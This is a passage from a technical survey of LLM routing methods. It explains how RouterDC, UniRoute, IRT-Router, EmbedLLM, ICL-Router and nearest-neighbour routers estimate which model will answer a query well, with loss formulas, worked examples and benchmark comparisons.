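*Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared routers that use frozen embeddings with routers that fine-tune the encoder, on seven benchmarks with a pool of five open models. On its scale, random choice scores 0 and the oracle 100. Choosing by the nearest past queries in a frozen embedding scored 19.5, while three methods that fine-tuned ModernBERT scored between 31.7 and 37.9. However, another method that used the same frozen embedding and also drew on the models' answers to similar queries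 scored 35.4, so fine-tuning accounts for only part of the difference.

### How RouterDC moves the vectors

*RouterDC* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows how fine-tuning can reshape the embedding space. It uses mDeBERTa, a small multilingual encoder, to turn each query into a vector, then sends the query to whichever of seven open language models has the most similar vector, measured by cosine similarity.

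The training signal comes from scores for each model on each query. For open-ended questions, the score is the share of several sampled answers that are correct. The three highest-scoring models become the query's positives, and models near the bottom with scores below 0.5 become its negatives. For each positive model, the loss is

−log [ e^(s₊) / (e^(s₊) + Σ e^(s₋)) ],

where s₊ is the query's similarity to that positive model and the sum runs over its similarities s₋ to the negatives. Reducing this loss pulls the query towards the models that answered well and pushes it away from those that answered badly. If the similarities are 0.5 to the positive and 0.4 and 0.1 to two negatives, the loss is 0.95. If training changes them to 0.9, −0.2 and −0.5, it falls to 0.46.

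Each fraction in the loss contains only one positive, so the loss does not push a query away from one good model to bring it closer to another. A query that three models answer well can end up close to all three, whereas a target that must sum to 1 would be split among them. Chen and colleagues designed the loss this way because the top two models' scores on a query were usually almost equal.

However, the rule sets no minimum score for a positive, so when only one of the seven models answers correctly, the loss also pulls the query towards two models that failed. The outputs also don't work well as probabilities. RouterDC applies a softmax to the cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so no model in a pool of seven can get more than 55%.

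This loss alone made training unstable, because similar queries sometimes got dissimilar vectors and went to different models. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second loss of the same form that compares queries with one another. They cluster the training queries by their embeddings from the original encoder. Training then pulls each query towards a random member of its own cluster and pushes it away from queries in other clusters.

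The two losses have equal weight and can work against each other. If the original encoder puts both remainder problems in one cluster, the loss between queries pulls them together even when the loss between queries and models pushes them apart. RouterDC thus gains stability by keeping some of the original encoder's measure of similarity.

Chen and colleagues report that RouterDC brings gains of 2.76% on tasks like those in training and 1.90% on other tasks. Later results are mixed. RouterDC was the best of the earlier methods in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, with a score of 37.9. But Perifanis and colleagues cite a published score of 61.33% for it on LLMRouterBench, below the best single model's score of about 69%.

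### Describing the query explicitly

The alternatives to a sentence embedding differ in which properties of the same query text they make easy for a small predictor to use.

SeLMRoute, from September 2026, replaces the embedding with 40 numbers that describe what a query requires. A decision model called JEV, which returns probabilities instead of text, answers 16 fixed questions about each query. Eight are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a correct answer depends on recent information, and each contributes the probability of "yes". The other eight grade a property, such as the depth of reasoning or the number of requirements to satisfy at once, on four levels. Each of these contributes four probabilities, for a total of 8 + 8 × 4 = 40. No question mentions a candidate model, so the same 40 numbers can be used with any pool of models.

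These numbers can separate queries on the same subject. The two remainder problems, for example, should get different probabilities for depth of reasoning, provided JEV detects that the second is harder. The probabilities also show how certain each judgment is. If JEV gives the four levels probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.20 for one query and 0, 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 for another, a single label would be level three for both, but the first judgment is much less certain.

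On LLMRouterBench, the 40 probabilities gave an average accuracy of 72.08%, about 0.9 points more than the sentence embedding. Reducing each answer to a single label gave 71.20%, though in a separate paired test the difference could have been due to chance. Perifanis and colleagues also removed the questions one at a time. Leaving out the question about the number of requirements lowered accuracy by 0.60 points, the largest drop, while leaving out mathematical or code reasoning slightly improved it. These effects are small, but they suggest that questions about a task's structure are more useful than questions about its subject.

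A fixed list of questions omits whatever its designers did not think to ask. When the test queries came from a domain absent from training, the sentence embedding scored 67.31% and SeLMRoute 65.66%, both below the best single model's overall score.

Asking the questions through JEV's remote service takes about 350 milliseconds per query and costs $0.0675 per thousand queries. Replacing JEV with Laya, an open-weight model run locally, reduced the time to 103 milliseconds but lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 70.5% under the same test procedure. When JEV was asked to choose a candidate directly from anonymous profiles, it did no better than the best single model, so the gain depends on learning from the models' records.

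Regular expressions can describe the text itself with much less computation. A regular expression is a search pattern, such as "any digit", and a program can count its matches without a neural network. The digit count for "Add 17 and 8." is 3. Lu, Zhang and colleagues built a router in September 2026 whose vector consists of 128 such measurements, including counts of capitalised words, short lines, mathematical symbols and code punctuation.

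They found the patterns using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of more interpretable features. They grouped 16,384 features of a small Gemma model into 128 families. Claude Opus 5 then wrote a pattern for each family and revised it so that its values would rise and fall with the family's activity across general text. They did not use the routing benchmarks in this process, and only the patterns are used at run time.

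With the same type of predictor on every representation, average accuracy over four benchmarks was as follows.

| Representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 128 regular expressions | 76.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last token | 76.41% |
| Counts of words and letter sequences | 75.70% |
| Best sentence encoder | 75.09% |
| Best single model | 73.50% |

The sentence encoders did worse than plain word counts, which fits the idea that similarity training discards details useful for routing. But the result depends on the predictor, and these scores come from decision trees, which can set a separate threshold for each count. When the router averaged the records of the nearest past queries, the regular expressions' score fell to 75.01%, slightly below all five sentence encoders.

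Counts also capture difficulty only indirectly. The digit count distinguishes the remainder problems, which contain six and eight digits, but it is the same for 7^222 as for 1^222, which is trivial. Surface patterns can also reveal which benchmark a question comes from. Lu, Zhang and colleagues removed the benchmarks' standard instructions to prevent this, but the patterns still grouped questions by source. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from recognising the benchmark, which would help less with queries from real users.

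The router takes a median of 2.2 milliseconds on a CPU, compared with 19.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a GPU, though very long queries can take more than 30 milliseconds. Rewording the queries in four different ways lowered the router's accuracy by an average of 0.81 points, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for the sentence encoders, but its average accuracy was still the highest.

### Reading the query and anticipating the answer

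Before a language model writes its first token, it processes the entire query in a stage called prefill. The internal vectors it produces during this stage, called activations, result from much more computation than a small sentence encoder performs. *LLM Router* (March 2026) describes a router that uses these activations to predict whether other models will answer correctly, including closed models whose own activations are unavailable.

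The router represents a query by the last token's vector from a layer in the upper half of an open model. To choose the layer, the researchers compare the queries that a candidate model answered correctly with those it got wrong. For each layer, they divide the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors by the spread within the groups, and they prefer the layer with the highest ratio. They then compress the vector, typically to 100 entries, and train a network to estimate the probability that each candidate answers correctly.

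*LLM Router* measures the quality of these estimates by AUC, the chance that a query the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing. For a pool of frontier models, the average AUC was 0.856 using activations and 0.804 for the best router using text embeddings. The activation router was 10.9 points more accurate than the best single model, and the embedding router was 8.3 points more accurate. A sentence embedding mainly represents what a query is about, while the activations seem to include more about how hard it is to answer. Another model's activations sometimes predicted a model's success better than its own did, so the predictions do not seem to depend on a model's special access to its own abilities.

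Better estimates did not always lead to better choices. In a pool that mixed large and small models, activations raised the average AUC from 0.807 to 0.882, but the router that used them beat the best single model by 1.2 points, compared with 1.1 for the embedding router. All the models were right on more than half of those queries, so the choice of model often made no difference. This may partly explain why Lu, Zhang and colleagues, who measured accuracy, found almost no benefit from larger Qwen2.5 encoders.

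Routing took 510 milliseconds, compared with 159 for the embedding router, and it requires running the open model. With a 35-billion-parameter encoder, routing added 0.76% to the cost of the answers and 0.79% to the total time. The added time was a small share because the chosen models took more than a minute per answer on average. For a two-second reply, the same half second would add 25%.

Lookahead predicts features of each model's answer before any model has written one. Whether a model succeeds depends on its answer as well as the query, and Huang and colleagues found that a router with access to the actual answers chose much better. Getting those answers would mean running every model, so they trained a small encoder to predict these features instead.

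In the stronger of the two versions, the encoder, ModernBERT-base, receives the query followed by 64 placeholder tokens for each candidate model. During training it learns to reconstruct the opening of each model's real answer. At first the input includes most of that opening, but training gradually hides more of it, from the end backwards, until only placeholders remain. At run time the encoder processes the query and placeholders in a single pass, without generating text, and the predictor uses the resulting vectors. These contain information about how each model is likely to respond, whereas a frozen sentence embedding is the same whichever models are in the pool.

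Lookahead scored 40.8, RouterDC 37.9 and an ordinary classifier 34.0, all with the same base encoder, on a scale where the oracle scores 100. Without the task of predicting answers, Lookahead's score fell by 6.8 points. On the two programming benchmarks, Lookahead sent every query to the pool's coding specialist. RouterDC got identical scores there, so recognising the subject was enough to match Lookahead on those benchmarks.

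With five candidate models, Lookahead took 20.9 milliseconds per query on a GPU, compared with 19.6 for the classifier. Lookahead did about five times as much computation, and the amount grows with each model added to the pool. Training it also requires the text of each model's answers, but many routing datasets keep only the scores.

Lookahead has trouble when the models' answers begin alike. Models often restate a mathematics problem before solving it, so the opening contains few clues to whether the solution will be right. In one arithmetic example, four of the five answers began with almost the same phrase, and Lookahead chose a model that got the problem wrong. On MATH, a benchmark of school and competition problems, Lookahead scored 36.2, slightly below the ordinary classifier's 36.5.

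## Estimating a probability for each model

Published predictors range from a single layer of weights to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The meaning of their outputs depends mainly on the loss, the measure of prediction error that the predictors are trained to reduce.

### Softmax and sigmoid heads

The simplest predictor is a linear head, which has one vector of weights per model, as in the opening example. In practice, linear heads also add a constant for each model. Take a query with φ(x) = (1, 2) and three models with the weights below.

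| Model | Weights w_m | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| C | (0, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

Engineers train a softmax head with cross-entropy,

loss = −Σ t_m · log q_m(x),

where q_m(x) is the softmax output and t_m is the share of the credit that the label gives to model m. If the label names A as the only winner, the loss is −log 0.507 = 0.68. With enough data, the outputs approach the best-model probabilities, under whatever tie rule produced the labels.

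Sigmoid heads learn with binary cross-entropy, which treats each model as a separate yes-or-no question:

loss = −Σ [ y_m · log p_m(x) + (1 − y_m) · log(1 − p_m(x)) ],

where y_m is 1 if model m answered correctly and 0 if it did not. These outputs approach the correctness probabilities. If A and B were right and C was wrong, the loss is about 1.5, and C accounts for nearly two thirds of it.

Under both losses, training lowers a score in proportion to how far the output exceeds its target, and raises it when the output falls short. Suppose A and B both answered correctly and the tie rule gave the label to A. B's softmax output is 0.31 and its target is 0, so training lowers B's score even though B was right. With the sigmoid head, B's target is 1 and its output is 0.73, so training raises the score. C's target is 0, so its sigmoid output of 0.62 is 0.62 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1,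 training subtracts 0.1 × 0.62 × (1, 2) from C's weights, which become (−0.06, 0.13). C's score on this query then falls from 0.5 to 0.19 and its probability from 0.62 to 0.55.

A softmax head also cannot show that every model is likely to fail. Subtracting 3 from all three scores leaves the softmax column unchanged, while the sigmoids drop to 0.18, 0.12 and 0.08. An operator needs the sigmoid values to warn the user about a hopeless query or to avoid paying for an expensive attempt at it.

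A head that picks the winner directly also has to learn the trade-off between quality and price from its labels. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, trained softmax routers on labels that name the model with the highest quality minus λ times cost, so each value of λ needed its own labels and training run. Across the three values Li tried, the routers' spending and quality often did not change steadily with λ. Sigmoid heads are trained without λ, so the operator can change it at any time.

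In a separate linear head, each entry of φ(x) raises or lowers the model's score by a fixed amount per unit, whatever the other entries are. Such a head cannot represent a model that does well on short mathematics questions and long essays but badly on long mathematics questions and short essays. Hidden layers between the embedding and the scores remove this limit, but they add weights and need more data. Separate heads also share no weights, so training on one model's failures does not improve the estimates for a similar model.

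When the records contain graded scores instead of right and wrong answers, engineers often replace binary cross-entropy with squared error. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) used sigmoid heads for benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers and squared error for a benchmark with graded scores. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average score, so the output estimates expected quality and can be used in the same formula with λ.

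### Fitting a softmax to reward scores

Zooter, the router that Keming Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a softmax without naming a winner. A reward model first scores every candidate's answer to a training query. The method then normalises these scores R_m into targets that add up to 1,

t_m = e^(R_m) / Σ e^(R_j),

and trains the router to reproduce them. Li lists its objective as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In its usual form this is Σ t_m · log(t_m / q_m(x)). The targets are fixed, so minimising it has the same effect as cross-entropy with soft labels.

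If the rewards for A, B and C are 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, the targets are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The softmax outputs in the table above were 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Training therefore raises the probabilities of A and B and lowers that of C, whereas a label marking only A as best would also have lowered B's. Each query also gives information about every model in the pool, which helps when two good answers are nearly equal.

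The targets depend on the scale of the rewards, however, which is arbitrary. Doubling the three rewards changes the targets to 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00, although the answers are still ranked in the same order. The normalisation also discards the overall level of the rewards. Rewards of −8.0, −8.5 and −11.0 give the same targets as the original three, even if all the answers are useless. Zooter's outputs are therefore relative preferences among the candidates, and an output of 0.60 does not mean a 60% chance of a good answer.

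### Averaging over the nearest queries

A nearest-neighbour predictor has no weights and no training loss. It stores the embeddings of past queries along with every model's score on each. For a new query it finds the k stored queries with the most similar embeddings and averages each model's scores over them:

p̂_m(x) = (1/k) · Σ y_m(x_i), summed over the k nearest queries x_i.

If k = 10 and a model answered 8 of the 10 correctly, the estimate is 0.8. With only ten results, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13, so a model with 7 successes might easily be the better one.

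With k = 100 the standard error falls to 0.04, which is still too large to separate models with similar probabilities. To distinguish true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.75 by two standard errors, the router would need about 550 neighbours, assuming that the two models' results are independent. But a larger k also brings in more distant neighbours, and eventually the average includes queries that have little to do with the new one. Tuning k means balancing the sampling error against the error from these less relevant queries for a given collection of records.

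### Li's case for simple predictors

Many researchers have moved to more elaborate predictors, but Li argues that most of the added complexity is unnecessary. Li compared twelve versions of the main designs on the same embeddings. The text tests used ten pools of 2 to 11 models, with scores from public leaderboards and from RouterBench, a collection of recorded model answers. Another ten tests used questions with images. Each predictor estimated every model's quality and cost, and Li scored the resulting choices by the quality they achieved across the whole range of budgets, with a maximum score of 100.

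| Predictor | Text | Text with images |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 64.91 | 85.69 |
| Linear | 53.14 | 71.68 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 52.68 | 72.12 |
| Graph network, k = 100 | 51.82 | 71.75 |
| Network with hidden layers | 51.71 | 68.11 |
| Attention over neighbours, k = 100 | 50.18 | 71.46 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 49.23 | 70.62 |
| Random choice | 40.35 | 56.25 |

The graph network links queries and models as nodes and passes information between them, while the attention router learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Neither beat a plain average over 100 neighbours. The plain average did much worse with only 10 neighbours, as its larger standard error would suggest. In a pool of Qwen2.5 models, it scored 39.67 with 10 neighbours, below the 41.98 for random choice, and 56.18 with 100.

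The results are better evidence for simple predictors in general than for nearest neighbours in particular. Linear regression scored higher than nearest neighbours on text, and the two were about equal over five runs on RouterBench, at 77.5 and 77.3 respectively. Some of the pools were little use for comparing predictors. For the Claude models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, nearest neighbours scored 52.77 and the oracle 52.98, so a better predictor could gain almost nothing. AlpacaEval also had only 563 stored queries, so 100 neighbours made up nearly a fifth of them.

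Li also reports that nearest neighbours took 66 seconds to route all the RouterBench test queries, compared with 85 for linear regression and at least 866 for the graph and attention routers. Linear regression needs only one dot product per model, far less work than searching through stored queries, so its slower time suggests that these figures partly measure the software around the predictors. The nearest-neighbour method does need extra storage, but only a modest amount. Each stored query takes about 3 kilobytes with 768-entry embeddings and ten models, so ten million would need 30 gigabytes. New records can go into the index within milliseconds.

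Nearest neighbours also lost the least when the test queries came from a different dataset than the stored ones, dropping 2.6 points compared with 3.3 for linear regression and about 4.5 for the attention routers with 100 neighbours. On those queries, nearest neighbours scored only 0.2 points higher than linear regression.

Nearest-neighbour routing did badly when Li had it choose a model directly, with each neighbour voting for its own best model and the query going to the model with the most votes. Both nearest-neighbour versions scored below 40 on text, while all ten other routers scored between 42 and 44. Li considers this test less reliable because it covers only three price settings. Still, voting ignores how much better each neighbour's best model was than the others, which averaging takes into account.

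### The locality argument

Li attributes the success of nearest neighbours to a property called locality. If two queries lie within a distance δ in the embedding space, any model's quality minus its cost differs between them by less than some small amount ε. Averaging over neighbours within that distance then gives an estimate that is off by less than ε. The model with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best model, because its own estimate may be too high by up to ε and the best model's too low by up to ε.

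The remaining question is how many stored queries are needed for every new query to have k neighbours within distance δ. Li covers the space with small balls and requires at least k stored queries in each. The number of balls grows as 1/δ^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. The intrinsic dimension can be much smaller than the number of entries in the vector. Li estimates that d is between 2 and 28 for RouterBench, whose embeddings have 768 entries.

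Halving δ multiplies the number of queries needed by 2^d, which is 4 when d is 2 and about 268 million when d is 28. RouterBench supplied 3,928 stored queries, so at the upper end of that range the argument gives no reason to expect close neighbours.

The proof also averages the models' true expected qualities on the neighbouring queries. Each real record contains only one right or wrong answer, and the resulting sampling error, 0.13 in the example with ten neighbours, adds to ε. Li's claim that neural routers need more data has weaker support. It relies on generalisation bounds, which give a number of examples that is enough for a network to learn, but not the minimum it needs.

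Li tested locality directly by measuring whether queries with similar embeddings also had similar rankings of the models. Agreement between rankings fell as the distance between embeddings grew, with correlations of −0.815 on a set of science questions and −0.875 on school mathematics. However, Li grouped the pairs by distance before looking for the trend, and averages over groups hide most of the variation between individual pairs. Locality can therefore hold on average but fail badly for two particular queries, such as the remainder problems with 7^2 and 7^222.

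Li recommends that engineers run the same correlation on their own records before choosing a predictor. During operation, a router can also check the distance to the k-th neighbour. If that distance is unusually large, the records contain few queries similar to the new one, and the operator may prefer a safe default model. A linear head doesn't provide this warning, because it returns a score for any vector.

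### Ability and difficulty

Examiners have long faced a similar estimation problem. A pupil's mark depends on both the pupil and the questions, and item response theory is a statistical method for separating the two. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, applied it to language models by treating each model as the pupil and each query as an exam question. Their main formula is

p_m(x) = sigmoid( a(x) · θ_m − b(x) ).

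Here θ_m is a vector of the model's abilities, b(x) is the query's difficulty, and a(x) is its discrimination, which determines how strongly success on the query depends on each ability. The router uses learned weights to compute a(x) and b(x) from the query's embedding. Training minimises binary cross-entropy, as it does for separate sigmoid heads.

With a single ability per model, the formula shows when a stronger model is worth its price. Suppose a strong model has ability 1.2, a cheap one has ability 0.6, and the discrimination is 2.

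| Difficulty | Strong model | Cheap model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 3 points |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 25 points |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 5 points |

Both models answer the easy query and both fail the hard one, so paying for the more expensive model makes sense mainly for queries of intermediate difficulty. But if each model has a single ability and discrimination is always positive, the models rank in the same order on every query. The router could then save money, but it could never take advantage of a model that is weaker overall but better at one kind of query. Song and colleagues use 25 abilities per model to allow for such specialists.

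The published values suggest that the 25 abilities add less information than their number implies. For GPT-4o mini, nearly every value with a prompt to reason step by step is about 1.25 times the value without it, which amounts to one overall difference in strength. Negative values are scaled up too, so the stronger version has the lower "ability" in several dimensions. The formula allows this because the discrimination a(x) can be negative, and a negative ability times a negative discrimination raises the score. The individual values are therefore hard to interpret, although Song and colleagues present interpretability as a main advantage of the method.

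The router was tested with a pool of 20 models. In the setting that put most weight on quality, it answered 80.7% of queries well for a total of $0.42, while GPT-4o alone answered 77.5% well for $12.93. It sent 80% of the hardest queries to DeepSeek-Chat and 99% of the easiest to a smaller Qwen model. However, the comparison does not include sending every query to DeepSeek-Chat, which alone averaged 81% on the training queries and costs $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Much of the gain over GPT-4o may come from having a cheap and strong model in the pool.

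The router identified the best model for only 2.7% of queries, less than the 5% expected from random guessing among 20 models. Song and colleagues attribute this to near-ties between models and to the weight their formula gives to price. A router can therefore be useful even if it rarely identifies the best model.

### Low-rank scores

Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmbedLLM*, started from the table of past results, with one row for each model and one column for each question. They assumed that a few underlying factors explain most of the table. Each model gets a short learned vector u_m, and a learned projection turns the query's embedding into a vector z(x) of the same length. The predictor multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products with learned weights c_j:

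p_m(x) = sigmoid( Σ c_j · u_mj · z_j(x) ),

leaving out a constant. Training again minimises binary cross-entropy. Mathematicians call such a model low-rank, because it rebuilds a large table from two much thinner ones.

This is a set of linear heads that share most of their weights. Zhuang and colleagues used 112 models and embeddings with 768 entries. Separate heads would need 112 × 768 = 86,016 weights. If each model's vector had 32 entries, the shared projection would have 768 × 32 = 24,576 weights and the model vectors would have 112 × 32 = 3,584, for a total of 28,160, about a third as many. Because the models share a projection, results for one coding model also help to determine the vectors of other coding models. After training, models of similar size or with the same specialism had similar vectors, although the training data didn't include the models' sizes or specialisms.

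IRT-Router's formula is nearly the same, since a(x) · θ_m is also the dot product of a query vector and a model vector. It also includes a difficulty term, b(x), which shifts every model's score by the same amount. Difficulty therefore cannot change which model is most likely to be right, but it changes the differences between the models' probabilities, and so how much more it is worth paying for a model that is more likely to be right.

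On 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks, the low-rank predictor forecast whether a model would answer correctly with 74.1% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for nearest neighbours. The difference grew from 0.7 points with 1,000 training questions to 2.6 with about 29,000. These results are hard to reconcile with a general advantage for nearest neighbours. The number of models probably explains part of the discrepancy. Li's pools had at most 11 models, which left few from which to learn a shared structure, and a linear low-rank predictor scored 52.7 on text, slightly below separate linear heads.

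Sharing hurts performance when queries change. In Li's test on unfamiliar datasets, the linear low-rank predictor lost 6.7 points, the most of any method and twice the loss of separate linear heads. Similarly, Zhuang and colleagues found that adding results from other benchmarks made their vectors worse at predicting how well models would do on GPQA's graduate-level questions. The factors that explain success on ordinary questions may not explain success on very hard ones.

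### Giving new models a vector

Providers keep releasing and withdrawing models, and some of the predictors above are easier to update than others. Adding a model to a softmax head changes every other model's probability, because the probabilities must sum to 1, so the engineer retrains the whole head. With separate sigmoid heads, the engineer trains only one new head, but the new model must first answer the training queries. A nearest-neighbour predictor needs no training, but it also needs the new model's results on the stored queries. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that EmbedLLM requires retraining when a model is added.

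A more flexible design treats the model as a second input:

p_m(x) = F( φ(x), ψ_m ),

where ψ_m is a vector that describes model m. Once training has fixed the function F, the engineer only has to compute ψ for a new model. The vector must therefore come from something that is available for any model and that relates to what the model can do.

IRT-Router computes a model's abilities from an embedding of a short text that gives the model's developer, release date and main features. Adding a new model takes almost no work, since it does not have to answer any queries, but the method works poorly. When Song and colleagues tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was absent from training, the router predicted the model's successes and failures with 67% accuracy and an AUC of only 0.62. A general description evidently contains little information about which queries a model will fail.

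Results on real queries describe a model better. UniRoute, proposed by Jitkrittum and colleagues, describes a model by how often it fails on each of several kinds of query. The engineer first embeds a set of training queries and groups them into K clusters with K-means, which places K centres and assigns each query to the nearest one. This set can be large because the step needs only the text of the queries. The engineer then takes a smaller validation set of queries with known answers and assigns each to its nearest centre. A new model answers the validation queries, and the shares it gets wrong in each cluster form its vector, ψ_m = (ψ_m1, …, ψ_mK).

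To route a query, the system finds the query's cluster, looks up each model's error rate there, adds the model's price term λ·c_m, and picks the model with the lowest total. Suppose the new model answers 20 validation queries in each of three clusters, and its price term is 0.05, while an existing model's is 0.02.

| Cluster | New model's error | Existing model's error | New model, with price | Existing model, with price | Choice |
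|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | new |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 | existing |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | new |

The new model starts receiving queries immediately, without any change to the encoder, the clusters or the other models' vectors. But the error rates are rough estimates. With 20 answers, the standard error on a rate of 0.10 is about 0.07, more than three times the new model's lead in the first cluster. More clusters make each group more uniform but leave fewer validation queries in each. With a single cluster, the router chooses the same model for every query at a given λ.

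A second version of the method lets a query belong partly to several clusters. A softmax over learned cluster weights gives the query's share in each cluster, and a model's predicted error is the average of its error rates in the clusters, weighted by those shares. For a query with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the new model's predicted error is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.18. The existing model's is also 0.18, so the router picks the existing model because it is cheaper. It would have picked the new model if the query had belonged entirely to cluster 1. Training fits the cluster weights to predict the successes and failures of the models already in the pool, using the same log loss as sigmoid heads.

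### What UniRoute's error bound requires

Jitkrittum and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accuracy the clusters can cost. They compare the cluster rule with an ideal router that knows each model's true error probability on every query and works under the same budget. Under a technical condition on the data, the cluster rule's extra error is at most

the average over queries x of max | P(m is wrong on x) − ψ_mk |,

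where the maximum runs over all models m and clusters k, and the probability is for x as a member of cluster k. The proof in their appendix arrives at twice this quantity. In either form, the bound is useful only if each model fails on individual queries about as often as it fails on their cluster as a whole.

That requirement is hard to meet. In the earlier example, a region has equal numbers of easy and hard queries, and a cheap model fails on 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Its average error is 42.5%, which differs from the true error rate by 37.5 points on every query. If all the clusters looked like this, the bound would allow a loss of 37.5 points, or 75 with the factor of two. Because the bound uses the maximum over models, one model whose error varies this much within clusters makes it useless, even if the router rarely chooses that model.

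The bound also uses the clusters' true error rates. A real router estimates these from a limited number of validation queries, and the bound does not include the sampling error. The result gives the condition under which clustering loses little, but an engineer still has to measure whether that condition holds.

The assumption held well enough in the experiments to be useful. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained on two thirds of EmbedLLM's 112 models and routed among the remaining third. Clusters of ordinary text embeddings nearly matched a router trained on all 112 models, with a separate head for each. These clusters gave the best trade-off between quality and cost in most comparisons, so learned cluster weights were often no improvement. Nearest neighbours did worse because only the small validation set contained results for the new models, while the clusters could still draw on the larger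 training set.

Another test changed the queries and kept the models the same. The routers were trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and tested on EmbedLLM's benchmark questions. Nearest neighbours did worse over the whole range of costs than a rule that ignored the query, with an area under the curve of 0.472 compared with 0.507. This contradicts Li's finding that nearest neighbours handle unfamiliar queries best, though the change from conversations to exam questions is larger than any Li tested. Clusters based on text embeddings, which represent a query's meaning with 768 numbers, reached 0.529. Clusters based on seven attributes of difficulty, such as whether a query needs several steps of reasoning, did better, at 0.545.

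Other systems obtain model vectors differently. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) describes CSCR, which compares precomputed model vectors with the query's embedding and picks the closest after adjusting for cost. *ABLE* (2026) computes each model's vector independently of the other models in the pool and trains only the projection from queries to these vectors. On EmbedLLM's data, it routed with 67.6% accuracy, slightly better than EmbedLLM's own vectors, which were trained for that task.

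### Using a model's full record

UniRoute reduces a model's results to one error rate per cluster, so two models that fail on different queries within a cluster can look identical. *ICL-Router* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the individual results. A model's profile is a list of 500 queries, each stored as a vector and marked "Yes" or "No" for whether the model answered it correctly. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, takes the profile and the new query and outputs the probability of "Yes". It does this once for every candidate, and the router sends the query to the candidate with the highest probability.

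Wang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult queries for the set of 500. Using a pool of eight models, they selected 125 queries that exactly one model had solved, and 125 each that exactly two, three and four had solved. Queries that all or none of the models solve show no difference between them. But a model's success rate on these 500 queries is a poor estimate of its success rate on ordinary ones, so averaging the marks, as UniRoute does, would be misleading. The predictor instead has to learn what each success or failure implies for a new query.

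Language models normally take text as input, so the first stage of training teaches the predictor to use vectors. A separate encoder embeds each query, a small network converts the embedding to the right length, and the predictor learns to reconstruct the query's text from the converted embedding. In the second stage, the predictor receives profiles and new queries and learns to output the correct answer, "Yes" or "No", using a cross-entropy loss. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 74.0% on benchmarks similar to those used in training.

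| Method | Similar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ICL-Router | 76.30% | 66.47% |
| Best model for each benchmark | 73.19% | 65.68% |
| EmbedLLM | 74.16% | 62.82% |
| RouterDC | 72.32% | 63.13% |
| Best single model | 69.10% | 59.77% |

A new model only has to answer the 500 profile queries before it can be added. When Wang and colleagues added five newer models one after another, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.9% on the similar benchmarks and from 66.4% to 69.9% on the new ones, with no retraining. These gains reflect both the strength of the added models and how well the router uses them. Accuracy rose from 74.9% with 100 profile queries to 76.3% with 500, then fell to 75.8% with 1,000.

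Part of ICL-Router's advantage over EmbedLLM may come from the size of its encoder, which has 8 billion parameters. With a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder, it scored 74.5% on the similar benchmarks, almost the same as EmbedLLM. ICL-Router also requires a lot of computation. Each routing decision used two networks about as large as the candidate models, which had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Producing one "Yes" or "No" takes far less computation than writing a long answer, but the predictor does this for every candidate, and Wang and colleagues optimised for accuracy alone. UniRoute's decision requires one small encoder, a search for the nearest centre and a table lookup.

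## Learning from comparisons and incomplete records

The predictors in the previous section mostly learn from a complete table of results, in which every model has answered every training query. Such tables are expensive to build. RouterBench has 36,497 queries (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *MixLLM*), so a table for 11 models requires generating and grading about 400,000 answers, and each new model adds another 36,497. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) notes that a router trained this way often needs new labels when the pool of models or the users' queries change.

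A router can also learn from cheaper data. Visitors to public websites vote between pairs of answers, and any company that runs a router can log how well its chosen model did. Both sources leave most of the table empty, so the router has to make assumptions about the missing entries.

### From votes to strengths

A vote records which of two answers to the same query someone preferred. The standard way to analyse votes is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each competitor a number for its strength. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), it underlies the leaderboard of LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. A leaderboard has one strength per model for all queries, but a router needs strengths that depend on the query:

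P(i beats j given x) = sigmoid(θ_i(x) − θ_j(x)).

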